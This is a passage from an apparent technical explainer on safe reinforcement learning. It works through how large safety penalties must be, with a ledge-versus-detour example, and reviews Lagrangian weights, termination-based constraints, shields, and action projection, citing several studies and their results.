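Yu and colleagues write the penalty as a potential difference, which has the advantage of keeping the reward function fixed during training. The running total in the state determines the penalty's current weight, whereas Lagrangian methods adjust the weight as the agent learns and so change the reward function. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A run 100 times as long would have about 10 times the total violation, or a tenth as much per step.

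In a test in a small environment where the policy with the highest reward breaks the constraint, the method's total violation grew more and more slowly over 32,000 steps, while that of two earlier algorithms kept growing in proportion to time. These results are averages over 10 runs.

The guarantee concerns averages. An agent that stays well within the limit can push the total z below zero, where the potential is flat, and can then violate the limit without a penalty until z rises above zero again. This is less of a problem for a transmitter, which can make up for a slow minute with a fast one, than for a robot on a ledge, where earlier careful trips do not undo a fall.

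## Penalties for unsafe states and how large they must be

The task reward at the fork has no term for falling, so more training only makes the agent choose the ledge more reliably. A large enough safety penalty can change that choice.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot can learn to do its task well and still exceed physical limits that its training did not enforce. The team trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a target under lunar gravity and place its gripper there at a given angle. One version had limits on speed, joint motion, torque and foot slippage, as well as limits against falls, collisions and hard impacts. Another had only the limits against falls, collisions and hard impacts. The second version did the task about as well but exceeded the knee-torque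 limit 13.92% of the time, compared with 0.006% for the first.

Some task rewards contain an implicit safety term. The standard task for a simulated hopping robot gives a constant bonus for every step the robot stays upright. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* removes this bonus from its test tasks because the bonus already encodes the safety goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step adds up to as much as 100, so a fall that ends the episode can reduce the robot's total discounted reward by up to 100 without any explicit penalty.

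### The workable range at the fork

Suppose the agent at the fork loses C when it falls. At the end of a route it now either gains 10 or loses C:

Ledge: 0.95⁴ × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05C) = 7.74 − 0.0407C

Detour: 0.95⁸ × (0.99 × 10 − 0.01C) = 6.57 − 0.0066C

Standing still is still worth 0.

| Penalty C | Ledge | Detour | Standing still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.74 | 6.57 | 0 | ledge |
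| 20 | 6.92 | 6.44 | 0 | ledge |
| 50 | 5.70 | 6.24 | 0 | detour |
| 200 | −0.41 | 5.24 | 0 | detour |
| 1,000 | −32.99 | −0.07 | 0 | standing still |

With no penalty, the ledge has an advantage of 1.17 over the detour, and each unit of penalty reduces that advantage by 0.0341. The detour therefore becomes the better route at a penalty of about 34. Above 990, the 1% chance of losing C outweighs the 99% chance of gaining 10, and the agent does best by not setting out. Any penalty between these limits produces the same best policy, under which the agent still falls once in a hundred trips, because a larger penalty doesn't make the detour safer.

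Now suppose the ledge is less dangerous, with a fall risk of 0.02 instead of 0.05. The lower limit rises from 34 to about 146. A rarer accident needs a larger penalty because the penalty counts only in proportion to the difference in risk between the two routes, and that difference has shrunk. If the ledge's risk fell further, to 0.012, the penalty would have to exceed about 470. (A designer who accepts a risk of 0.03 could leave the agent on the ledge in both cases. The larger penalties are for one who insists on the safer route.)

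In this calculation, the size of C needed depends on how attractive the dangerous route is and how much riskier it is, not on how bad a fall would be. A designer who sets C according to the severity of a fall may therefore get the wrong behaviour. If the reward for the goal doubles, both limits double. If the discount factor drops from 0.95 to 0.9, the ledge route's shorter length matters more and the lower limit rises to about 69.

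### The crash rate that a reward accepts

The calculation also works in reverse, from a given penalty to the risk the agent will take. An agent that can only attempt a route or stand still will attempt it as long as the chance of a fall is below

10 / (10 + C)

With a penalty of 50, this threshold is one in six. The penalty is large enough to steer the agent away from the ledge at this fork, but if the detour were closed, the agent would cross a ledge with a 16% chance of a fall.

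In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this kind of test to published reward functions for self-driving cars. For each reward with enough published detail, they worked out how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. For example, if an agent earns 1 for every 100 metres and loses 100 for a crash, it breaks even at one crash every 10 kilometres. Even under the most cautious reward they could test, driving would score better than staying parked at a crash rate far above their estimate for drunk teenage drivers. The comparison was one of eight simple checks, and they found flaws in nearly all the rewards they examined.

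The agents in those studies did not necessarily drive that badly. An agent may drive carefully because doing so also covers the most distance, or because a crash ends the episode and prevents it from earning more reward. The test shows how reckless a policy could be and still earn the highest reward, and a designer can work this out by hand before training an agent.

### Penalties that are large enough in general

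The designer could find the right penalty at the fork because they knew every probability. Two theoretical results give a sufficient penalty for whole classes of environments.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues consider tasks without discounting in which an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. A penalty is sufficient if it exceeds

(R_max − R_min) × D / K

and is also worse than the lowest ordinary reward. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. D, the "diameter", is the largest number of steps that any policy needs on average to finish an episode. K, the "controllability", is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of a safe ending, measured in the state where the two policies differ most.

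At the fork, rewards lie between 0 and 10, the longest route takes 8 steps, and the chances of arriving safely are 0.95 and 0.99, so K is 0.04. The formula gives 10 × 8 / 0.04 = 2,000. One policy can earn at most 10 × 8 = 80 more than another in task reward, and the safer policy lowers the chance of a fall by at least 0.04, so a penalty above 2,000 always outweighs the extra task reward.

This figure is large enough for any task with those rewards, and a particular task may need much less. Without discounting, the detour already has a higher return than the ledge, so this task needs no penalty. If every step reduced the reward by 0.2, the ledge would have the higher return again, and a penalty of about 10 would be enough. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that with any smaller penalty the best policy is unsafe, whatever the task reward. The fork is a counterexample to that part of their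 theorem, but not to the part about the penalty being sufficient.

A penalty of 2,000 is also far above 990, the point at which standing still becomes the best choice. The theory rules this out by treating a policy that never finishes as infinitely bad. On a real task with a time limit or discounting, doing nothing may well be an option, and the formula does not prevent the agent from choosing it.

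*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* starts from different assumptions. The environment has no randomness, and from any irrecoverable state the violation comes within H steps. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses C at every step from then on. The best policy never takes an unsafe action if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

In the worst case, an agent that can no longer avoid an unsafe state earns the highest reward, r_max, for H steps before the penalties begin, while a safe agent earns only the lowest reward, r_min, forever. The formula makes the penalties large enough that the safe agent still has the higher return.

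With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that comes within 10 steps requires a penalty of 0.106 per step. Because this penalty continues forever, it is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6. The single penalty must be 65 if the violation may take 50 steps and 173 if it may take 100, because discounting reduces the weight of later penalties.

This bound does not include the probability of the accident, because without randomness an irrecoverable state always leads to a violation. The bound therefore cannot be used at the fork, where both routes carry some risk and neither guarantees a fall. In the setting without randomness, the best policy avoids every violation, while in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' result it only makes violations as unlikely as possible. Both results concern the best policy for the penalised reward, and an agent in training may be far from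 that policy.

### Estimating the penalty during training

A designer who does not know D and K cannot use the first formula directly, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest values seen so far.

The estimated penalty was tested on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles, where any collision ends the episode. The three methods it was compared with, two of which limit expected cost, learned short, risky routes and kept colliding. The estimated penalty sharply reduced collisions but also reduced the return, partly because the robot was rewarded for moving towards the goal and a detour earns less of that reward.

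The estimate leaves out the division by K, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that in a random environment the agent will raise the penalty gradually as accidents lower its value estimates. That may not be enough when the risks are small. In the discounted version of the fork, the highest value is 10 and the lowest starts at 0, so the penalty starts near 10. It needs to reach 34, but it grows only if falls push some state's estimated value below zero. The agent could therefore settle on the ledge even if it estimates the penalty exactly as instructed.

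### Learning from falls

An ordinary agent learns from a penalty only after it falls, and one fall is weak evidence about a route that is safe 95% of the time.

With a penalty of 50, the two routes are worth 5.70 and 6.24 on average, but the results of single trips vary widely. To separate the averages by two standard errors, the agent needs about 1,800 trips on each route, with about 90 falls from the ledge and 18 from the detour. A penalty of 200 widens the gap enough that 200 trips on each route suffice, with about 12 falls in total. The agent therefore needs fewer trips and falls to learn from a penalty well inside the workable range than from one just above the lower limit. No penalty brings the number of falls to zero. A shield could prevent them, but then the penalty for falling would never apply, and the designer would have to choose a reward for the blocked action instead.

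An agent with a model of its environment can learn to avoid accidents before they happen. The algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* trains several neural networks to predict the next state, then uses them to simulate ten steps ahead from states the agent has visited. It applies a penalty whenever a simulated run reaches an unsafe state, and recalculates the size of that penalty during training from the highest and lowest rewards observed so far. On four simulated walking and running robots, it achieved returns comparable to those of several model-free safe methods, with far fewer safety violations.

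The paper also proves a guarantee for learned models. The model must predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent must judge each action by the worst state in that set. If some action then scores at least as well as receiving the lowest reward at every step, the action the agent picks is safe. The guarantee does not cover the version tested in the experiments, where the researchers averaged over the networks' predictions because using the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. Some violations were also unavoidable because the networks had to learn from real experience, starting with data from an agent that acted at random.

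### Penalties that swamp the task

Large penalties can hinder learning, which is a risk for designers who choose a huge penalty because they cannot calculate the lower limit. In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' small grid world with a lava pit, where the agent does not always move in the direction it chooses, large penalties made training take longer. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) point out in *CSPO* that large penalties can also amplify errors in the estimates from which a deep network learns.

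In the fork example, a penalty of 900 leaves the detour barely the best choice, with a value of 0.60. An agent would need about 40,000 trips, including 400 falls, to establish with the same confidence that the detour is worth more than standing still.

A learning agent may stop travelling long before that. Suppose it keeps an estimate of each route's return and, after every trip, moves that route's estimate a tenth of the way towards the return it received. After many safe trips, the detour's estimate is about 6.6. One fall lowers it to −54. If the ledge's estimate is already negative, the agent then stands still, and it would take 21 safe detour trips in a row to raise the detour's estimate above zero. An agent that acts at random 5% of the time, choosing evenly among the three options, would take about 1,260 decisions to make those trips. With a penalty of 50, the same fall would lower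 the estimate only to 2.7, and the agent would keep travelling.

A smaller learning rate would reduce how much a single large penalty changes the agent's estimates, but it would also slow learning. The agent would still have the difficult task of estimating a small average from results that are almost always slightly positive and very occasionally catastrophic.

### When a violation ends the episode

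Many environments end the episode at a violation, which stops any further negative rewards as well as positive ones. In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' four-state chain, an agent can therefore get a higher return by entering the unsafe state than by continuing to the goal.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* makes the penalty permanent, so an agent can't end its negative rewards by entering an unsafe state. The algorithm assigns the unsafe state a value of −C / (1 − γ), the discounted sum of these endless penalties, so it doesn't need to simulate them.

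Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues' lunar robot exposes a less obvious form of the problem. Their training method, Constraints as Terminations, subtracts nothing for a violation. Each violation instead cancels a share of the reward from that step onwards, as if the episode had ended with some probability. The robot maximises the expected value of

sum over t of γᵗ × (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)…(1 − δₜ) × rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and δₜ is the probability of termination at that step. The training program calculates δ for each limit as

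δ = p × (size of the violation / largest violation seen in training)

with the fraction capped at 1, and uses the highest δ among all the limits. For soft limits, such as those on speed and torque, p rises to 0.25 during training. For hard limits, such as the one against falling, p is 1, so any full violation cancels everything that follows.

The difficulty arises when the reward itself contains penalties. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for high power consumption from the task reward, for instance, and the factor (1 − δ) shrinks both terms. A robot that breaks its torque limit loses part of its task reward, but its power penalty also shrinks. This weakens the penalty when it is most needed, because the motions that break torque limits are the ones that use the most power.

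Consider a step with a task reward of 2 and a power penalty of 3.

| Violation at this step | δ | Reward with a power penalty | Reward with a power bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1.00 | 3.10 |
| Soft limit, largest size | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.33 |
| Hard limit, largest size | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, the robot scores better the more seriously it breaks the rules. The same factor also multiplies the rewards of all later steps. If the next 100 steps would each have brought −1, a single large soft violation improves their total from −100 to −75.

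Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues' remedy is to make every term of the reward zero or positive. They replace the penalty for high power with a bonus for low power:

exp(−power / μ)

where μ is a fixed reference level. The bonus is 1 when the robot uses no power, 0.37 at the reference level and close to zero far above it. The last column of the table uses three times this bonus at the reference level, so the reward is 2 + 3 × 0.37 = 3.10. Shrinking a positive number always makes it smaller, so termination now always costs the robot something.

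The case against penalties is somewhat weaker than Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues' discussion suggests. If the task reward exceeds the penalties at each step, the total is positive and termination still lowers it. The robot gains from a violation only when the total is negative. But totals are often negative early in training, when the robot moves clumsily and earns little for the task, so the rule against penalties seems worth following. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues derive the rule from the formula, and their comparisons remove limits but do not compare the two forms of reward.

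Positive rewards are also risky, because an agent can collect them by doing nothing. At the fork, a bonus of more than about 0.5 for each step without a fall would make standing still forever the best policy. The lunar robot's episodes last a fixed ten seconds, which limits how much it can gain this way, but the task reward still has to outweigh the bonus for saving power.

With the remedy in place, the robot broke no hard limit in 5,000 simulated episodes on easy terrain, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.06% of episodes. It exceeded its soft speed limit 11.58% of the time. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues say this is expected because some targets were 2.5 metres away, and a robot that kept to 0.25 metres per second would need all ten seconds to reach them. They describe soft limits as strong preferences, which the robot will override when the task reward is large enough.

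### Weights that change during training

If nobody knows the right penalty in advance, the training program can search for it. Lagrangian methods do this by measuring how often the agent breaks a limit and adjusting the penalty's weight λ (the Lagrange multiplier) after each round of training. For a fixed weight, the agent simply maximises

reward − λ × cost

where the cost might be 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. After each round, the program updates the weight:

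λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − limit))

The number η sets how fast the weight changes. Too many falls raise it, and fewer falls than the limit allows lower it.

Suppose the limit at the fork is a 0.03 chance of a fall and η is 10. The weight starts at zero, so the agent takes the ledge, whose risk exceeds the limit by 0.02. Each round raises the weight by 0.2, and the agent stays on the ledge for 172 rounds, until the weight passes 34.3. With 20 trips per round, it falls about 172 times before it changes route. The detour's risk is 0.02 below the limit, so the next round lowers the weight by 0.2, and the agent returns to the ledge and alternates between the two routes from then on.

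Belouadah and colleagues describe both effects in deep reinforcement learning. The weight lags behind the agent's behaviour, so violations continue while it is too small, and the agent becomes too cautious once it has grown too large. Their method, CSPO, adds a correction that acts immediately, but only while the agent is over the limit. The correction is smaller when the cost is more sensitive to small changes in the network, to avoid overshooting.

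The CSPO paper compares the method with eleven others on nine simulated tasks, each with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. A standard Lagrangian method finished above the limit on four tasks, though by less than 2 on three of them. CSPO finished below it on all nine. It did not always earn the most reward, and on one running task another method that stayed within the limit earned over 40% more. Each result comes from five training runs.

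Other methods start with a penalty that is too large and then relax it. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a sufficiently conservative penalty keeps an agent safe when it plans with a learned model. The conservative penalty alone is impractical, so the method adjusts it according to what happens in the environment.

### A fixed penalty that worked

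Fixed penalties can still be useful despite their problems. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) trained a simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot to walk without tilting more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in any direction. The reward was the robot's forward speed minus a weighted penalty for tilting. When rewarded only for speed, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees.

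| Method | Violations during training | Final speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned fixed penalty | 3 in 25,000 steps | about 0.3 m/s |
| CRPO (ignores the task reward while over the limit) | 0 in 25,000 steps | about 0.3 m/s |
| ROGER (weights adjusted at every step) | 1 in 50,000 steps | 0.6 m/s |

A Lagrangian method did worse than all three, with tilts of about 20 degrees and violations on an estimated 2% of steps.

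The fixed penalty probably worked because it applied to tilting rather than falling. The robot lost a little reward for every small lean, so it got a signal long before it was in danger and did not have to fall to learn. It also started from a standing position and learned in small steps. The penalty for falling at the fork has none of these advantages, since the agent gets no signal until the accident happens. A designer who can measure how close the agent is to danger should probably base the penalty on that measurement.

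Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong found the fixed weight by grid search, training the robot repeatedly with different weights and keeping a good one. The count of three violations excludes those from the discarded runs. Violations in a simulator do no harm, but on a real robot the search could cause more falls than the final training run avoids.

ROGER, their own method, needs no such search. Let Δ be the sum, over all limits, of (estimated penalty / limit)², capped at 1. The task reward gets a weight of 1 − Δ, and the penalties share a weight of Δ according to their contributions to it. If the robot's estimated sideways tilt is half the limit and it does not tilt forwards or back, Δ is 0.25 and the reward for speed still has a weight of 0.75. At the limit, the speed reward has no weight, and the robot learns only to stand straighter. The penalty estimate includes a margin of three standard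 deviations to allow for random exploration.

Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight can change within a single stride, which may explain why ROGER had so few violations. A real robot of the same type then learned to walk with ROGER in about an hour. It completed five trials without a fall, although five successes are consistent with a fall rate of up to 45%. The method assumes that the robot's state changes gradually as it approaches a limit. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong also tested it on a simulated one-legged hopper, which does not meet this assumption. There, ROGER reduced violations but did not rule out falls.

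The comparison also depends on the set-up. CRPO had no violations here, but Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite an earlier study in which a four-legged robot trained with the same method had about 960 violations per 1,000 episodes.

### What a limit on the average allows

Lagrangian and related methods usually limit the expected cost. At the fork with a limit of 0.03, the best policy within the limit chooses the ledge or the detour with equal probability. Its risk is exactly 0.03, and it earns 7.15, more than the 6.57 from always taking the detour. A limit on the average therefore allows the agent to take the ledge half the time, though whoever set the limit may have expected the agent to avoid it altogether.

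Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) make a more general version of this objection in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. A limit on expected cost permits catastrophic violations as long as they are rare enough, and an agent can offset them by being overcautious the rest of the time. Their method gives the agent a running total of its costs and penalises only the amount above the budget, so a low-cost episode cannot offset a high-cost one. In a simulated driving task, an agent with an ordinary limit kept its average cost just under the budget, but its cost in single episodes often exceeded the budget and was sometimes more than double it. The version that penalised only the excess went over the budget much less and earned slightly less reward.

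A second kind of averaging is over training rounds. Some proofs for adaptive methods show only that the average violation over all rounds approaches the limit. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, object that caution in some rounds can then cancel violations in others, and that such a guarantee doesn't cover the final policy. The alternating agent at the fork satisfies this kind of guarantee. Its average risk after the first 172 rounds is 0.03, but if training stops on the wrong round, the designer deploys an agent that always takes the ledge.

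Wolf and colleagues instead prove a result for the final policy, for agents that aim to explore an environment as widely as possible within a limit. They use a fixed penalty function that grows with the square of the agent's excess over the limit. For environments with finitely many states, the proof guarantees that the expected violation is below a chosen tolerance, which can be small but not zero.

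A squared penalty leaves some violation because it is almost flat near the limit, so a slight excess adds almost no penalty. If an agent at the fork can choose how often to take the ledge, and its penalty is 10,000 times the square of its excess risk, its best policy takes the ledge on 54% of trips. Its risk is then 0.0315, above the limit of 0.03. Multiplying the penalty by ten reduces the excess to a tenth, but no finite penalty of this form removes it.

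## What reward a blocked action receives

When an agent at the fork proposes the ledge and the shield sends it down the detour, the environment returns a reward only for the detour. The designer has to decide what reward, if any, the agent should record for the ledge.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to assign rewards when the shield replaces a blocked action. In both, the agent updates its estimate for the executed action with the reward it received. For the blocked action, it uses either a negative reward as punishment or the same reward as for the executed action. A designer can also leave the blocked action's estimate unchanged, as masking always does. An agent that isn't told about the shield updates only its estimate for the action it proposed, using the reward from the executed action.

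### One trip from the fork

Suppose the agent proposes the ledge, and the shield blocks it and substitutes the detour. The agent arrives safely and earns a return of 0.95⁸ × 10 = 6.63. Its estimates for both routes start at 0, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the number the agent records. If the designer punishes the blocked proposal, the punishment is −10.

| What the agent records | Ledge after one trip | Detour after one trip | Ledge in the long run | Detour in the long run |
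|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour: its own return. Ledge: nothing | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 6.57 |
| Ledge: the detour's return. Detour: nothing | 0.66 | 0 | 6.57 | 6.57 |
| Both routes: the detour's return | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.57 | 6.57 |
| Detour: its own return. Ledge: −10 | −1 | 0.66 | −10 | 6.57 |

(The long-run figures assume that the agent still proposes each route now and then.)

With the shield on, all four agents end up on the detour and earn 6.57 on average, but they differ once the shield is off. If the ledge gets credit for the detour's return, the agent values both routes at 6.57 and has no reason to avoid the ledge. Small chance differences between the two estimates then determine which route it takes. The ledge's estimate is correct while the shield is on, because proposing the ledge leads to the detour, but it does not reflect what happens on the ledge itself.

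If training leaves the ledge's estimate unchanged, the result depends on its starting value. Designers sometimes start all estimates high so that the agent tries everything. If both routes start at 10, the detour's estimate falls to 6.57 with experience while the ledge's stays at 10, so the agent walks onto the ledge as soon as the shield is off. Starting at 0 can also fail. If every step gives a reward of -1 and the goal is far away, the agent has negative estimates for everything it has tried, so a blocked action that is still at 0 has the highest estimate.

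The outcome is harder to predict with a neural network. If the network represents the two routes similarly, its value estimate for the ledge rises along with its estimate for the detour, even though the agent has never been on the ledge.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, have a related weakness, because training can leave a masked action's score unchanged. Suppose the agent gives each option a score and chooses with probability proportional to the exponential of that score. All three scores start at 0, and the shield masks the ledge. Training raises the detour's score and lowers the score for standing still by the same amount, until the agent takes the detour 99% of the time. The scores are then 2.30 for the detour, −2.30 for standing still and 0 for the ledge. Their exponentials are 9.95, 0.10 and 1, so without the mask the agent takes the ledge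 on 9% of trips.

Punishing a blocked action lowers the ledge's estimated value, whatever its starting value. The punishment can be small, because any recorded value below 6.57 ranks the ledge below the detour, whereas a penalty for actual falls has to exceed 34 to do the same. But the effect wears off if the agent keeps learning without the shield and the task reward still includes no penalty for falls. The agent's random trips along the ledge then earn 7.74 on average, and after about 26 of them the ledge's estimate rises from −10 to above 6.57, so the agent prefers the ledge again. From a starting value of 0, this would take about 18 trips.

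Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training, whichever of their two rules is used. Punishing blocked actions doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, and giving them the substitute action's reward may well leave unsafe actions in it.

Their experiments also suggest that punishments can interfere with the task. In a grid world of 15 × 9 cells with a moving opponent, the only shielded agent that found the best path submitted a ranking of three actions and received no punishment for corrected ones. Agents that submitted a single action or received punishments settled on worse paths. In a smaller grid world, however, an agent that ranked three actions and received punishments did reach the highest reward.

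### Training with a shield and playing without one

In 2022, Könighofer and colleagues tested whether agents can learn safe behaviour from punishments for blocked actions. They call a shield "informed" if it sends the agent a negative reward for every action it blocks. The agent then learns about unsafe actions without having to crash.

The experiment used deep Q-learning on the two-player Snake game described earlier, with 270,000 training steps for each agent. One agent trained without a shield. Another had a shield that blocked actions with a collision risk above 0.01 and gave no feedback. Two more had informed shields, with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.5, which deducted 100 from the reward for each blocked action, the same penalty as for losing a game.

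The reward in the third set of experiments encouraged reckless play. The agent earned 10 for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. It could win by cutting off the other snake, which required getting close to it. After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield whose limit was 0.01.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Average reward without a shield | Wins with a shield | Average reward with a shield |
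|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Shield without feedback, limit 0.01 | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| Informed shield, limit 0.01 | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, limit 0.5 | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

When tested without a shield, the agent trained without one won 172 more games than the agent whose training shield gave no feedback. Punishing blocked actions at the same limit recovered 78 of those 172 wins. These differences are too large to be luck over 1,000 games, but each row seems to come from a single trained policy, so luck in training could have contributed. When the agents were tested with a shield, the spread from 906 to 925 wins was small enough to be chance.

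An earlier agent in the same study had a more cautious reward, with 30 for each apple and nothing for cutting off the opponent. Every 10,000 training steps, the researchers tested it in 1,000 games without a shield. Again, the agent trained without a shield had the fewest collisions. Punishments from the strict informed shield reduced collisions considerably, while those from the loose one made little difference.

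During training, the order was reversed, and every shielded agent earned more than the unshielded one. A designer who compared only the training curves would therefore have picked the wrong agent for use without a shield. The curves were a better guide for choosing an agent to use with a shield. In a simpler experiment, a shielded agent that considered only the distance to the next apple won 96 of 100 games with its shield in place, while an agent trained without a shield won 54.

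Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the punishments may have had a weak effect because actions that could lead to a collision later, which the informed shield punishes, are harder for the agent to recognise than actions that cause a crash at once. This is plausible, because the shield looks 15 steps ahead and the network has to learn to imitate its calculation from pictures of the board.

The agents' strategy probably also mattered. All three agents that trained with a shield learned to win by cutting off the other snake rather than by keeping their distance and eating apples. This strategy works well when a shield prevents crashes, but much less well without one. A shielded agent also rarely gets into the positions that follow a mistake, so it has little practice escaping them. But this lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with the loose shield met more danger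 in training than the one with the strict informed shield and still did slightly worse.

### Removing the shield while the agent still learns

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) report a more encouraging result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their agents used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, to learn six grid-based tasks with incomplete observations, such as crossing a maze of traps or reaching a door without meeting a faster robot. The shield masked every action that could lead to an unsafe state or a dead end.

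Some agents trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes and then continued without it. The researchers switched the shield off at once for some of these agents. For others, they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agent increasingly experienced the consequences of its unsafe actions. The table gives violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one violation possible per episode.

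| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents stayed almost entirely safe when the shield was faded out, but not when it was removed suddenly. The shield allowed no violations in the first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 violations must have happened in the remaining 4,000, or nearly one for every two episodes.

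The most important difference from Snake is that the agents in Carr and colleagues' study kept learning after the shield was gone. In Snake, Könighofer and colleagues tested fixed policies, which could not correct a bad estimate for an action that the shield had always blocked. Carr and colleagues' agents could correct it, and in most of the tasks a penalty for violations gave them a reason to. The penalty was 1,000 for falling into a trap in the maze or being caught by a patrolling robot in another task, and 10 for picking up a dangerous rock. In two tasks, a violation carried no penalty, and the agent only missed the 10 it would have earned at the goal.

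A shielded agent can more easily outperform an unshielded one in tasks where the unshielded agent rarely reaches the goal. In the task with the faster robot, random moves without a shield reached the door about 1% of the time. In the task with patrolling robots, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner for a reward of −100, when the best possible was 991. Shielded agents reached the goals more often early in training, so they had successes to learn from. In Snake, by contrast, the unshielded agent learned to play well.

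The calculation for the masked agent at the fork suggests why gradual removal helped so much. With the mask off, that agent had a 9% chance of choosing the ledge. If it faced 20 such decisions per episode, it would take at least one unsafe action in 85% of episodes. If the shield still applied 95% of the time, the same agent would take an unsafe action on fewer than 0.5% of its decisions. Most episodes would then have no violations, and each violation that did occur would lower the probability of the unsafe action before the shield was reduced further.

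Even so, 27 violations during learning may be too many. Carr and colleagues recommend removing a shield mainly when it is overcautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical for safety. The method also requires that safe behaviour earn the most reward. At the fork, an agent whose shield faded out would gradually learn that the ledge earns more reward than the detour, unless a penalty for falling made the detour the better route.

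### When projection makes different proposals look the same

Projection complicates this because many proposals lead to the same executed action. For the fans and pumps in the server hall, the safety layer changes both (0.8, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.4), and it leaves a proposal of (0.2, 0.4) unchanged. The three proposals lie on a line perpendicular to the limit, and they all produce the same temperature and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

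When a shield replaces a range of unsafe actions with the same safe action, an agent that learns by small adjustments gets no signal about which way to move within that range. Suppose an agent controls a single force with a safe limit of 1 newton, and the best force is 0.5 newtons. If the agent proposes 3 newtons, the shield applies 1 newton, and the agent receives the reward for 1 newton. It would receive the same reward for proposing 2.9 or 3.1 newtons, so it has no reason to move in either direction and may never find the best force.

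Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with projection. Both use an actor network, which proposes actions, and a critic network, which estimates values. The actor shifts its proposals in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

In one approach, the projection belongs to the environment. The critic estimates the value of each proposal, and a perfect critic is flat along every line of equivalent proposals. In the other approach, the projection is the last layer of the actor, and the critic estimates only the values of safe actions. Its estimates then have a normal slope, but the actor has to calculate how a change in its proposal affects the executed action. In the server hall, if the proposal is over the limit, changing it by (x, y) changes the executed action by

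(0.1x − 0.3y, −0.3x + 0.9y)

A change of (3, 1), which runs straight across the limit, gives (0, 0), so the actor again loses the signal that should guide it back to the safe set.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the projection is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. For algorithms that choose actions with some randomness and use a critic that values states instead of actions, the individual updates are also identical. The approaches differ for algorithms that always propose the same action in the same state. In tests with one such algorithm, TD3, treating the projection as part of the environment worked clearly better on three of four tasks and about equally well on the fourth. They attribute the advantage to the critic's errors. A learned critic is never perfectly flat, so the actor can still be updated, whereas the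 derivative of the projection across the limit is always exactly zero.

### Penalties for corrections

The usual remedy is to deduct a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

reward − w × ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.40 for the proposal (0.8, 0.6), 0.10 for (0.5, 0.5) and zero for (0.2, 0.4). The agent now receives a different penalty for each proposal, so it learns to propose actions closer to the safe set.

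If the projection is part of the actor, designers add the squared correction to the actor's loss, because a penalty in the reward does not restore the missing signal. This term pulls proposed actions only as far as the boundary of the safe set, where the correction becomes zero. It also ignores future corrections that an action may lead to. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the total of future penalties, so the actor can move further inside the safe set if that avoids later corrections.

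The two remedies, a second critic and a direct penalty, were tested on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use, and steering a point past obstacles to a goal. For TD3 with the projection in the actor, both remedies improved the results on every task. The direct penalty did better on the obstacle task, and the second critic did better on the other three. On each task, at least one of these improved versions matched or beat the other approach with a penalty in its reward, but the improved versions needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

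These comparisons use the best of four values of w for each method, so a designer who has to guess the weight may do worse. On the pendulum, a large weight in the reward could make the results much worse.

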